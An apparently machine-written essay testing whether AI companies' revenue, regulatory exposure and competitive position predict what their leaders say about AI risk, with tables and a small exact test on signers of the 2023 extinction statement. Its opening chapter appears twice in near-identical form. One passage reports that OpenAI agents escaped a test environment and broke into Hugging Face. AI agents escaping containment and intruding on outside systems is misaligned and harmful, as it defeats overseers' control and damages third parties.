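# Do business models predict what AI company leaders say publicly about risk?

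## The companies, their income and five explanations of what their leaders say

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and the firms that supply them profit from the same boom, but their leaders disagree in public about how dangerous the technology is. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in AI development. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, quickly agreed with him. Six weeks later Anthropic filed the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, in which it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also reports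 that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent.

In a September interview with CBS, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at "0%" and called such warnings irresponsible. He said the people who issue them "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). The same accusation could be made against Huang, since AI development at full speed helps Nvidia sell chips, as Hong (2026) points out in a later article, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*.

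So each side can point to the other's business to explain what it says. Whether such explanations are any good depends on what they are meant to explain.

### What there is to explain

A risk statement is any public comment by a company leader, whether a warning or a reassurance, about how likely or serious harm from AI is. A company leader is a chief executive, founder or chief scientist who speaks for an AI company or is seen by the public as doing so. Nvidia counts as an AI company here because the industry depends on its chips.

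The type of harm a leader describes matters as much as the tone. Existential risk means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Other statements concern deliberate misuse (cyberattacks, biological weapons), the concentration of wealth and power, or harms already under way, such as invasions of privacy. A leader can warn about some of these and reassure about others, so a single label such as "not worried" can leave out part of what they say. Huang told the news outlet Axios in July 2026 that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense", but he also calls AI safety "paramount", and in late September Nvidia launched a product to stop AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from exceeding their authority.

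Huang's and Amodei's estimates also have different time frames, so they do not strictly contradict each other. Huang's zero applies to 2030, while Amodei's 10 to 25 percent, as Nolan gives it, has no deadline. Huang's estimate conflicts more directly with that of Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the research on making models do what people intend. Hubinger put the chance of AI causing a mass-extinction event within this decade above 10 percent, according to *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁* (2026), from the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻.

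Statements about risk, such as "AI could kill everyone," are also distinct from policy positions, such as "governments should pass a law," and a leader may hold either view without the other.

### Three things about a company that might predict it

A company's business model is what it sells, to whom, and who finances it until it makes a profit. Three features of a company's situation might predict what its leader says about risk.

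The simplest explanation is revenue source, meaning the product and customers that bring in most of a company's money. Regulatory exposure is how much the company stands to gain or lose from current or proposed rules, including rules that aren't about AI. Competitive position covers whether the company leads or trails its rivals and what it needs from investors to keep up. A company can be ahead and still need a lot of outside money. For example, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in number of business customers in April 2026, according to data from the payments company Ramp reported in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

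The table lists the main companies as of late 2026. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A company with open weights lets anyone download them and run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

| Company | Main source of revenue | Chief regulatory exposure | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips for data centres | US export controls on advanced chips | Open |
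| Alphabet, with Google DeepMind | Advertising; cloud services | US antitrust rulings on search and advertising technology | Main models closed, smaller ones open |
| Microsoft | Business software and cloud services | Competition inquiries into cloud and software licensing | Some open, some closed |
| Amazon | Online retail; cloud services earn much of the profit | US antitrust suit over its marketplace | Some open, some closed |
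| Meta | Advertising | Child-safety lawsuits; European privacy and competition rules | Llama models open, some later ones closed |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT subscriptions; sales to businesses and developers | Laws on frontier models; copyright suits | Main models closed, a few open |
| Anthropic | Sales of Claude to businesses | Laws on frontier models; dispute with the Pentagon | Closed |
| SpaceX, with its AI division | Satellite internet and rocket launches | Launch and spectrum licences; federal contracts | Current models closed, some older ones open |

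The companies in the table have financial ties to one another. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the prospectus that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and that almost half of its sales come from customers who buy Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three also compete with Anthropic for users, and Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI. If a warning by Amodei helped sell Claude, some of the proceeds would go to companies whose own leaders had given no such warning.

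Google DeepMind is the hardest company to classify. Google bought the laboratory in 2014, and Google's parent, Alphabet, makes its money mainly from advertising and cloud services. If Hassabis speaks for a frontier laboratory, a warning of catastrophe from him fits the idea that people who sell powerful models talk up their power. The same warning counts against that idea if he speaks for an advertising company, since advertisers gain nothing from hearing that AI might end the world. Because the classification can change the result, it has to be made before anyone looks at the statements. It is probably best to treat Hassabis as the leader of a laboratory whose funder is unusually willing to wait for returns, and then to check whether the result holds under the other classification. Musk raises a milder version of the problem, because rockets and satellites pay for SpaceX's AI division, but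 he at least runs the whole company.

### Five accounts

The *product-promotion account* holds that leaders warn of danger because danger implies a powerful product. The journalist Brian Merchant gives a full version in *AI Generated Business* (2024), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. He argues that a product that may be all-powerful is more attractive to managers who hope to save on labour. He says many of the people involved clearly believe in the risks, and he does not accuse anyone of lying, but he argues that the risks "serve marketing purposes regardless". If this account is right, warnings should come mainly from companies that sell models, and should cluster around product launches and funding rounds.

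Merchant's best example of danger as a sales pitch is from 2019. In February OpenAI held back a text generator, saying it was too dangerous to release, and got more press than at any time since its founding. In March it announced a new structure that would let it take investors' money, and in July it made a $1 billion deal with Microsoft. This order of events fits the explanation, but Merchant also notes that by July OpenAI was talking less about safety and more about what a general AI could do for medicine and the climate. If danger was the sales pitch, OpenAI relied on it less once it had something to sell. The pitch may instead be that the technology is powerful, and calling it dangerous is only one way to imply that.

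According to the *regulatory-advantage account*, leaders warn about risk to obtain rules that hurt their rivals more than their own companies. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, collect this argument from several critics, including journalists at Politico. They argue that frightened legislators turn for advice to the companies that seem to understand the threat, and that the resulting rules require paperwork that large companies can handle but small ones cannot. If this account is right, leaders who warn about risk should also support particular rules and resist those that would burden their own companies. Critics of Anthropic see that pattern in California, where the company opposed the AI safety bill SB 1047 and later endorsed SB 53, a successor that Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, calls far weaker.

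Huang offered a variant of this explanation, telling CBS that the people who warn about AI want to escape existing laws. One request in Amodei's essay fits that description. He asked governments to let AI developers coordinate on safety standards without violating antitrust law. That request is consistent with wanting to form a cartel, but also with believing that no company could safely slow down alone.

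The *distraction account* comes mostly from researchers who study harms that AI is already doing. They argue that talk of distant catastrophe draws attention and money away from present problems, and that companies welcome this because the present problems are the ones people sue over. Bristow and colleagues list copyright and surveillance among the questions that companies avoid this way. If they are right, leaders who warn of extinction should say little about copyright or surveillance. Huang used the same word against the opposite concern in September, when he dismissed existential fears as a "distraction" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*).

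The *reassurance account* makes the opposite prediction, that leaders with a financial interest in AI will play down its risks. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) argues that people whose careers and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development will find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe, and compares them with the tobacco and oil companies that denied the harm their products did. This account doesn't require anyone to lie either. Yampolskiy quotes Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. He also wrote that people in the industry could not be counted on to support limits that went against their own interests. If this account is right, industry leaders should generally sound calm about risk, and those with the most to lose from a slowdown should sound calmest. It fits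 Huang well but is a poor fit for the chief executives who asked for a slowdown.

The last explanation is the *prior-belief account*, in which leaders say what they already believed and their beliefs shaped the company they built or joined. Anthropic explains itself this way. In the document that sets out Claude's intended character, which Lansing quotes, the company describes its existence as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the front. If this account is right, a leader's warnings or reassurances should predate the business and stay the same when the leader changes employer. Musk and Altman both warned of existential danger before OpenAI existed, which Merchant documents and which is some of the evidence for this account. Merchant also provides the main objection, that Musk already had competitive reasons to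 want Google's AI work slowed.

### Why "self-interest" predicts nothing by itself

Product promotion, regulatory advantage and distraction all predict that leaders will warn about risk, while reassurance predicts that they will sound calm. All four are theories of self-interest, so saying only that executives promote their own financial interests explains either kind of statement and predicts neither. An observer could call Amodei's warnings marketing and compare Huang's reassurances to the tobacco industry's, but could have explained their statements just as easily if the two had swapped positions.

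To predict what a leader will say, one has to state beforehand, from facts about the company, which position would serve its interests. This is not straightforward even for Nvidia, which should be the easy case. A slower race would mean fewer chip sales. But Hong observes that a turn towards security against rogue agents would also raise demand for chips, and Nvidia now has a safety product to sell. My guess is that the first effect on sales is much larger, and somebody could check this.

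## The companies, their income and five explanations of what their leaders say

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and the firms that supply them profit from the same boom, but their leaders disagree in public about how dangerous the technology is. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in AI development. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, quickly agreed with him. Six weeks later Anthropic filed the prospectus for its initial public offering, which told investors that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports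 that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, disagrees. In a September interview with CBS, he put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at "0%" and called the warnings irresponsible. He said the people who issue them "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Huang is open to the same accusation, since AI development at full speed helps Nvidia sell chips, as Hong (2026) points out in a later article, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*.

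So each side can explain the other by its business. Whether such explanations are any good depends on what exactly they have to explain.

### What there is to explain

A risk statement is anything a company leader says publicly about how likely or serious harm from AI is, whether the statement warns or reassures. A company leader is a chief executive, founder or chief scientist who speaks for an AI company, or whom the public sees as speaking for one. Nvidia counts as an AI company here because much of the industry runs on its chips.

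The type of harm matters as much as the tone. Some statements concern existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Others concern deliberate misuse (cyberattacks, biological weapons), the concentration of wealth and power, or harms already under way, such as invasions of privacy. One person can warn about some of these and reassure about others, so a single label such as "not worried" can leave out much of what they say. Huang told the news outlet Axios in July 2026 that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense", yet he calls AI safety "paramount". In late September, Nvidia launched a product for stopping AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from exceeding their authority.

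Huang's and Amodei's estimates also cover different periods, so they do not strictly contradict each other. Huang's zero applies to 2030, while Amodei's 10 to 25 percent, as Nolan gives it, has no deadline. Huang's estimate conflicts more directly with that of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making models do what people intend) at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance of AI causing a mass-extinction event within this decade above 10 percent, according to *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁* (2026), from the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻.

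It also helps to separate statements about risk, such as "AI could kill everyone," from policy positions, such as "governments should pass a law," because a leader may hold either view without the other.

### Three things about a company that might predict it

A company's business model is what it sells, who buys it, and who finances the company until it makes a profit. Three features of a company's situation might predict what its leader says about risk.

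Revenue source, the simplest explanation, is the product and the customers that bring in most of the company's money. Regulatory exposure is how much the company stands to gain or lose from existing or proposed rules, including rules that aren't about AI. Competitive position is whether the company leads or trails its rivals and what it needs from investors to keep up. A company can lead and still need a great deal of outside money. For example, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in number of business customers in April 2026, according to data from the payments company Ramp reported in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), but it also has commitments to buy computing power that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts at roughly $800 billion.

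The table lists the main companies as of late 2026. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A company with open weights lets anyone download them and run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

| Company | Main source of revenue | Chief regulatory exposure | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips for data centres | US export controls on advanced chips | Open |
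| Alphabet, with Google DeepMind | Advertising; cloud services | US antitrust rulings on search and advertising technology | Main models closed, smaller ones open |
| Microsoft | Business software and cloud services | Competition inquiries into cloud and software licensing | Some open, some closed |
| Amazon | Online retail; cloud services earn much of the profit | US antitrust suit over its marketplace | Some open, some closed |
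| Meta | Advertising | Child-safety lawsuits; European privacy and competition rules | Llama models open, some later ones closed |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT subscriptions; sales to businesses and developers | Laws on frontier models; copyright suits | Main models closed, a few open |
| Anthropic | Sales of Claude to businesses | Laws on frontier models; dispute with the Pentagon | Closed |
| SpaceX, with its AI division | Satellite internet and rocket launches | Launch and spectrum licences; federal contracts | Current models closed, some older ones open |

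The incomes of the companies in the table are partly linked. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft handle almost half of its sales through their cloud marketplaces, according to its prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). All three also compete with Anthropic for users, and Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI. If a warning by Amodei helped to sell Claude, some of the proceeds would go to companies whose own leaders may have given no such warning.

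Google DeepMind is the hardest to classify. Google bought the laboratory in 2014, and its parent, Alphabet, makes its money from advertising and cloud services. If Hassabis warns of catastrophe as the leader of a frontier laboratory, the warning fits the idea that people who sell powerful models talk up their power. But the same warning counts against that idea if he is classified as speaking for an advertising company, since advertisers gain nothing from hearing that AI might end the world. The classification therefore has to be settled before anyone looks at the statements. It is probably sensible to treat Hassabis as the leader of a laboratory with unusually patient funding, and then to check whether the result holds under the other classification. Musk raises a milder version of the problem, because rockets and satellites bring in most of SpaceX's money, but Musk, unlike Hassabis, runs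 the whole company.

### Five accounts

According to the product-promotion account, leaders warn of danger because danger implies a powerful product. The journalist Brian Merchant gives a full version in *AI Generated Business* (2024), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. He argues that a product that may be all-powerful appeals more to managers who hope to save on labour. He writes that many of the people involved clearly believe in the risks, but that the risks "serve marketing purposes regardless". If this is right, warnings should come mainly from companies that sell models, and should cluster around product launches and funding rounds.

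Merchant's best example is from 2019. In February OpenAI held back a text generator, saying it was too dangerous to release, and got more press than it had for anything since its founding. In March it announced a new structure that would let it raise more capital, and in July it announced a $1 billion deal with Microsoft. This sequence fits the view that talk of danger is a sales pitch. But Merchant also notes that by July OpenAI was talking less about safety and more about what a general AI could do for medicine and the climate, so any such pitch had faded just when the company had something to sell. The technology's power may be what sells, and calling it dangerous may be only one way to imply that power.

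According to the regulatory-advantage account, leaders warn about risk to get rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, collect this argument from several writers, including a Politico reporter. The argument is that frightened legislators turn for advice to the companies that seem to understand the threat, and the resulting rules bring paperwork that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. If this is right, leaders who warn about risk should also support particular rules and oppose those that would burden their own companies. A critic can find that pattern in California, where Anthropic opposed one AI safety bill, SB 1047, and later endorsed another, SB 53, which Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, calls far weaker.

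Huang offers his own variant, that the people who warn want relief from existing laws. One request in Amodei's essay fits that description. According to 华尔街见闻, he asked governments for legal support so that AI developers could coordinate on safety standards without violating antitrust law. Companies that wanted to form a cartel would ask for the same thing, but so would someone who thought that no company could safely slow down alone.

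The distraction account comes mostly from researchers who study harms that AI is already doing. They argue that talk of distant catastrophe draws attention and money away from present problems, and that companies welcome this because the present problems are the ones they get sued over. Bristow and colleagues list copyright and surveillance among the questions that companies avoid in this way. If they are right, leaders who warn of extinction should say little about either. The word "distraction" is now also used to dismiss the warnings themselves. Huang applied it to existential fears in September, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*.

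The reassurance account makes the opposite prediction, that financial interests lead people in the industry to play down risk. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argues that people whose careers and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development will find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe, and compares them with the tobacco and oil companies that denied the harm their products did. The argument doesn't require them to be lying, and Yampolskiy quotes Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. If the account is right, calm should be the norm in the industry, and the leaders with the most to lose from a slowdown should be the calmest. This fits Huang well but fits the chief executives who asked for a slowdown poorly.

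The last explanation is that leaders say what they already believed, and that those beliefs shaped the company they built or joined. Anthropic explains itself this way. In its document on Claude's intended character, quoted by Lansing, the company calls its existence "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the front. If this explanation is right, a leader's warnings or reassurances should predate the business and persist when the leader changes employers. Merchant provides some evidence for it, since Musk and Altman both warned of existential danger before OpenAI existed, but also raises the objection that Musk's rivalry with Google already gave him reasons to want its AI work slowed.

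### Why "self-interest" predicts nothing by itself

Four of the explanations assume that leaders speak in their own interest. Product promotion, regulatory advantage and distraction predict warnings, while reassurance predicts calm statements. The general claim that executives talk in their own interest predicts neither, because it can explain whatever they say. An observer who holds this view can call Amodei's warnings marketing and compare Huang's reassurances to those of tobacco companies, but could also have explained the opposite statements from each of them.

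To predict what a company's leaders will say about risk, one has to state beforehand, from facts about the company, which statements would serve its financial interest. This is hard even for Nvidia, which should be the easy case. A slower AI race would reduce its chip sales, but Hong observes that a shift towards security against rogue agents would raise demand for chips, and Nvidia now has a safety product to sell. The loss from a slower race is probably much larger than these gains, but that would have to be checked against sales figures.

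What Anthropic's leaders will say about risk is harder to predict from its business model. More than 80 percent of its revenue comes from business clients, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, and a chief executive who tells such clients that the technology may escape human control is taking a commercial risk. Anthropic also told investors that its stance on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). After it refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and the company now warns that customers may delay purchases because of the dispute. These risks seem to give its leaders reasons to say less about danger. Its competitive position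 may, if anything, give them a reason to say more, because a slowdown that bound every company would leave Anthropic near the front. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. It is not obvious which of these interests is stronger.

### Comparisons that could separate the accounts

Revenue alone does not easily explain the September agreement. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Business customers fund one laboratory, ChatGPT subscribers another, advertising a third and satellites the fourth. All four compete to train frontier models, while Nvidia's Huang sells chips to the whole industry. Competitive position therefore sorts these five men better than revenue does. But five is a small sample, and the four had also just been alarmed by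 the same incident. In July, more than 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Nvidia knew about the incident too, and one of its vice presidents said the company's new product could have stopped it.

A deeper flaw in comparing companies is that people who fear AI start or join companies that promise caution. Belief and business model would then be correlated even if money had no influence on what anyone said.

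One way around this problem is to follow one person as their business changes. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in 2019 he said that OpenAI had never made any revenue and had no current plans to. If his warnings since then have grown stronger or weaker with what OpenAI needed to sell, that would support the self-interest explanations, while steady warnings would support prior belief. But the technology has changed along with the business, so someone who sounds different in 2026 may be responding to eleven years of new evidence.

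Comparing what one company tells different audiences holds the date and the technology fixed. If its warnings are meant to promote the product, customers and investors should hear the strongest ones; if they are meant to win favourable rules, legislators should. Sincere warnings should sound much the same everywhere. Nolan, comparing Anthropic's prospectus with those of other companies, called its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest that any company going public has made. Mowshowitz, comparing it with what Anthropic says elsewhere, complained that existential risk comes up only briefly and that the company plays down the danger "quite a lot". Only Mowshowitz's comparison bears on whether the company changes its message for investors. A prospectus is still an odd place to test sincerity, because US law lets shareholders sue over serious risks that a company left out, so its lawyers have reason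 to include a warning whether or not anyone at the company believes it.

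## Revenue source: what sellers of models, chips, cloud services and advertising have said

Sorting companies by what they sell is the simplest test of whether customers' money shapes what leaders say about risk. The product-promotion account predicts warnings from sellers of frontier models, while the reassurance account predicts the calmest statements from the companies that earn the most from AI, which since 2023 have been chip sellers.

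Two collections of statements cover most of the companies. *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk*, by Garrison Lovely, a journalist who reports on the AI industry, gathers what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction up to December 2024. At that time, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. Lovely argued in a companion essay, *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (2024), that if fear of extinction served these firms' interests, their chiefs should have been spreading it. He found only one who explicitly did, Musk. The fullest record of later statements is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine developers of AI models and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026.

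### Cloud services, online shopping and phones

In June 2023 WIRED asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, whether he agreed with Altman that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was coming. Nadella said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". He expected AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at nearly any task) to bring abundance to eight billion people. Four months earlier he had been more cautious, telling CBS that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened and that companies should therefore start with uses in which humans are unquestionably in charge.

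Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and chairman, said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord killing everyone was "overhyped". In December 2023 he said he thought AI was much more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told shareholders in April 2024 that the benefits of AI would "astound us all" and did not mention extinction. Apple sells phones and computers. When a television interviewer asked its chief executive, Tim Cook, about extinction in June 2023, he called for regulation but did not answer the question.

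All of these statements predate the OpenAI agents' break-in of July 2026 by more than two years, so they are weak evidence of what the four men think now. They are evidence against the idea that large technology companies in general play up the risk of extinction, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that sellers of models do, since Apple had no frontier model to promote. The Amazon and Microsoft cases are hard to reconcile with either claim. Each company had invested in a laboratory whose chief executive was issuing warnings, so it would have shared in any sales those warnings brought.

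### Chips

Huang's best-known early remarks come from a New Yorker profile of November 2023, which Lovely excerpts. The writer, Stephen Witt, told Huang that a video of a robot apparently recognising its own hands had unsettled him. Huang replied that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". He said it only processed data and that he had never once worried about it. He was less relaxed in front of an audience, where he acted out a doomsday AI that escapes its computer and starts pressing buttons, and said that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop. Lovely could not tell whether Huang meant that this would never happen or that nobody should allow it. The second reading would be a kind of warning, and Lovely thinks enforcing such a ban would take regulation.

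By July 2026 Huang was dismissing human extinction as nonsense. At a Salesforce conference in September, he said "Enough predictions" and called forecasts of doom "hurtful", according to Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026). His estimate of the danger seems hardly to have changed in nearly three years, though he has grown much more hostile to people who disagree.

By Lovely's figures, Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release, so the reassurance account fits Huang better than any other leader. The prior-belief account also predicts his steadiness. But Nvidia was already the main supplier of AI chips in November 2023, so his interests hardly changed over the period either. His remarks from before the boom would be a better test.

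### Advertising

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has played down the risk of extinction from AI since at least 2016. An interviewer asked him that year whether fear of an AI takeover was "valid" or "hysterical", and he chose "more hysterical". He compared people who worried about it to someone in the 1800s worrying about plane crashes before planes existed. In April 2024 he made a narrower claim, that nothing Meta or others were developing over the next year came close to posing existential risks. His main worry was that an untrustworthy government or company would have a much stronger AI than everyone else's. That worry supports releasing models openly, as Meta then did.

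There is some evidence that Zuckerberg had a commercial motive for playing down AI risk. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely quotes, Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him that the talk of danger made little sense, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with their push into AI. This is Metz's account of Zuckerberg's motive, and Zuckerberg may also have believed what he said. Still, few other reassurances on record come with such an explicit reason.

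Meta's message on risk then changed, although its source of revenue stayed the same. The Future of Life Institute wrote in the previous edition of its AI Safety Index, from winter 2025, that Meta and its leaders rarely addressed extreme risks. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, had called such concerns "complete B.S." By July 2026 the institute saw growing emphasis on catastrophic risk at Meta, which it dated to a change of leadership in 2025. Alexandr Wang, the new head of AI, had co-written a paper before joining Meta that warned superintelligence could help rogue actors engineer bioweapons.

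Meta made its money from advertising both before and after Wang joined, so its people appear to have mattered more than its revenue source. But the evidence is weaker than the institute's wording suggests. The two statements it quotes from Wang after he joined are about building products responsibly and taking superintelligence seriously, and neither mentions extinction. The other main evidence is Meta's revised safety framework, which the institute's own rules exclude from this indicator because of the type of document it is.

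The Future of Life Institute reports that, within the same corporation, DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks and Google's do not. Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, has compared AI to nuclear energy and said it is unclear how controllable superintelligence will be. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. In 2026, according to the institute, he spoke of the digital divide and changes to the workforce.

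Both men work for the same advertising-funded corporation, so its revenue source cannot explain the difference. Their roles might, since Hassabis made his career building frontier models and Pichai answers to shareholders for the whole business. Pichai's record is also less uniform than the summary implies. When he was asked about the downsides of AI on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2023, he said that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology. The presenter's voice-over then explained this as losing control over disinformation and fake images. Lovely could not tell whether Pichai had meant that.

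### Models

Leaders of companies that depend on selling models speak differently about risk, although they should sound alike if selling models made them warn. Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, from early 2026, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25 percent. Reporters attribute to him a range of 10 to 25 percent, which he gave at least as early as an October 2023 podcast for the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". He included misuse of models by people or states, conflict between nations and society failing to cope, so the range was not purely an estimate of extinction.

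Altman's position is harder to classify. In February 2026 he told a summit in India that "we probably need superintelligence to figure out new governance mechanisms", which would mean relying on superintelligence to work out how to govern it. That year OpenAI published a policy paper that proposed "containment playbooks" for rogue AI systems that copy themselves. Musk told jurors in his lawsuit against Altman that AI "could kill us all".

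Arthur Mensch runs Mistral, a French company that, like Anthropic, sells models to businesses. He has called warnings about extreme risk "distraction tactics", and believes some large companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that would lock out smaller ones. He has also said he does not believe in AGI because he is a strong atheist and sees talk of AGI as really being about creating God. Zhang Peng, who runs the Chinese developer Z.ai, went further than Amodei in urging caution. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Some employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed, but none of those companies' leaders did, according to the Future of Life Institute.

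Opinions about risk vary about as widely among people who sell models as in the industry as a whole. Someone who thinks warnings about risk serve to promote the product could reply that talk of danger only helps sell models that might plausibly be dangerous, and that Mistral's models trail the frontier. That reply is reasonable, but it attributes what leaders say to their company's competitive position rather than its revenue source.

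### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for the world to give reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" the same kind of priority as preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Executives across the industry could sign or not sign the same sentence, which makes their responses easier to compare than interviews, where every interviewer asks something different. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that a longer statement might have buried the message and that people might have objected to small details (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). The center confirmed signatures by email or through personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

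Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed. So did other senior people at their companies, including Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, also signed, as did James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. Nadella, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Jassy, Bezos, Cook, Huang and Musk are not on the list as it stood on 31 May 2023, and Meyer noted that nobody from Meta had signed. Bill Gates and two co-founders of Musk's company xAI added their names later, but Gates had held no formal position at Microsoft since 2020.

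Musk's absence from the signatories shows that a signature is a crude measure of concern about AI. He had called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That pause would have delayed the laboratories' work. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) found that 18 of 19 leading AI executives and investors did not sign. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

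The heads of the three laboratories did not sign the letter, which would have interrupted their work, but they did sign the one-sentence statement, which required nothing of them. Meyer suspected they signed it because it made the technology sound powerful and left the companies free to carry on. He may be right about their motive, but Nadella and Zuckerberg did not sign even though the statement required nothing of them either, so signing had at least some meaning.

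### An exact test

The heads of three frontier laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, signed. The heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Nvidia and Google (apart from DeepMind) did not. There are 84 ways to choose three companies out of these nine, so if signing had nothing to do with a company's business and three had signed at random, the probability of this exact split would be 1/84, or about 0.012. Researchers often treat a result with a probability below 0.05 as unlikely to be chance, so this looks like a clear result.

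The probability depends on how the companies are coded. Microsoft could count as a signer because two of its senior executives signed. Google could too, because Manyika signed, though his claim to speak for the company is weaker. DeepMind could count as an advertising-funded company, since advertising pays for it. Under every coding, all the laboratories signed, so the probability is the number of ways to pick that many companies from the signers, divided by the number of ways to pick that many from all nine companies.

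| Coding | Laboratories | Signers | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the head's signature counts | 3 | 3 | 1/84, about 0.012 |
| Microsoft also counts as a signer | 3 | 4 | 4/84, about 0.048 |
| Microsoft and Google both count as signers | 3 | 5 | 10/84, about 0.119 |
| Only heads count, DeepMind grouped with advertising | 2 | 3 | 3/36, about 0.083 |
| All of these changes together | 2 | 5 | 10/36, about 0.278 |

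Each of these codings is plausible. The first follows the ordinary idea that a chief executive speaks for the company. The second is also reasonable, because a chief scientist can count as a company leader and Horvitz's post at Microsoft is close to that. Moving DeepMind alone raises the probability that chance would produce the pattern above 0.05, and recoding three companies raises it above 0.25.

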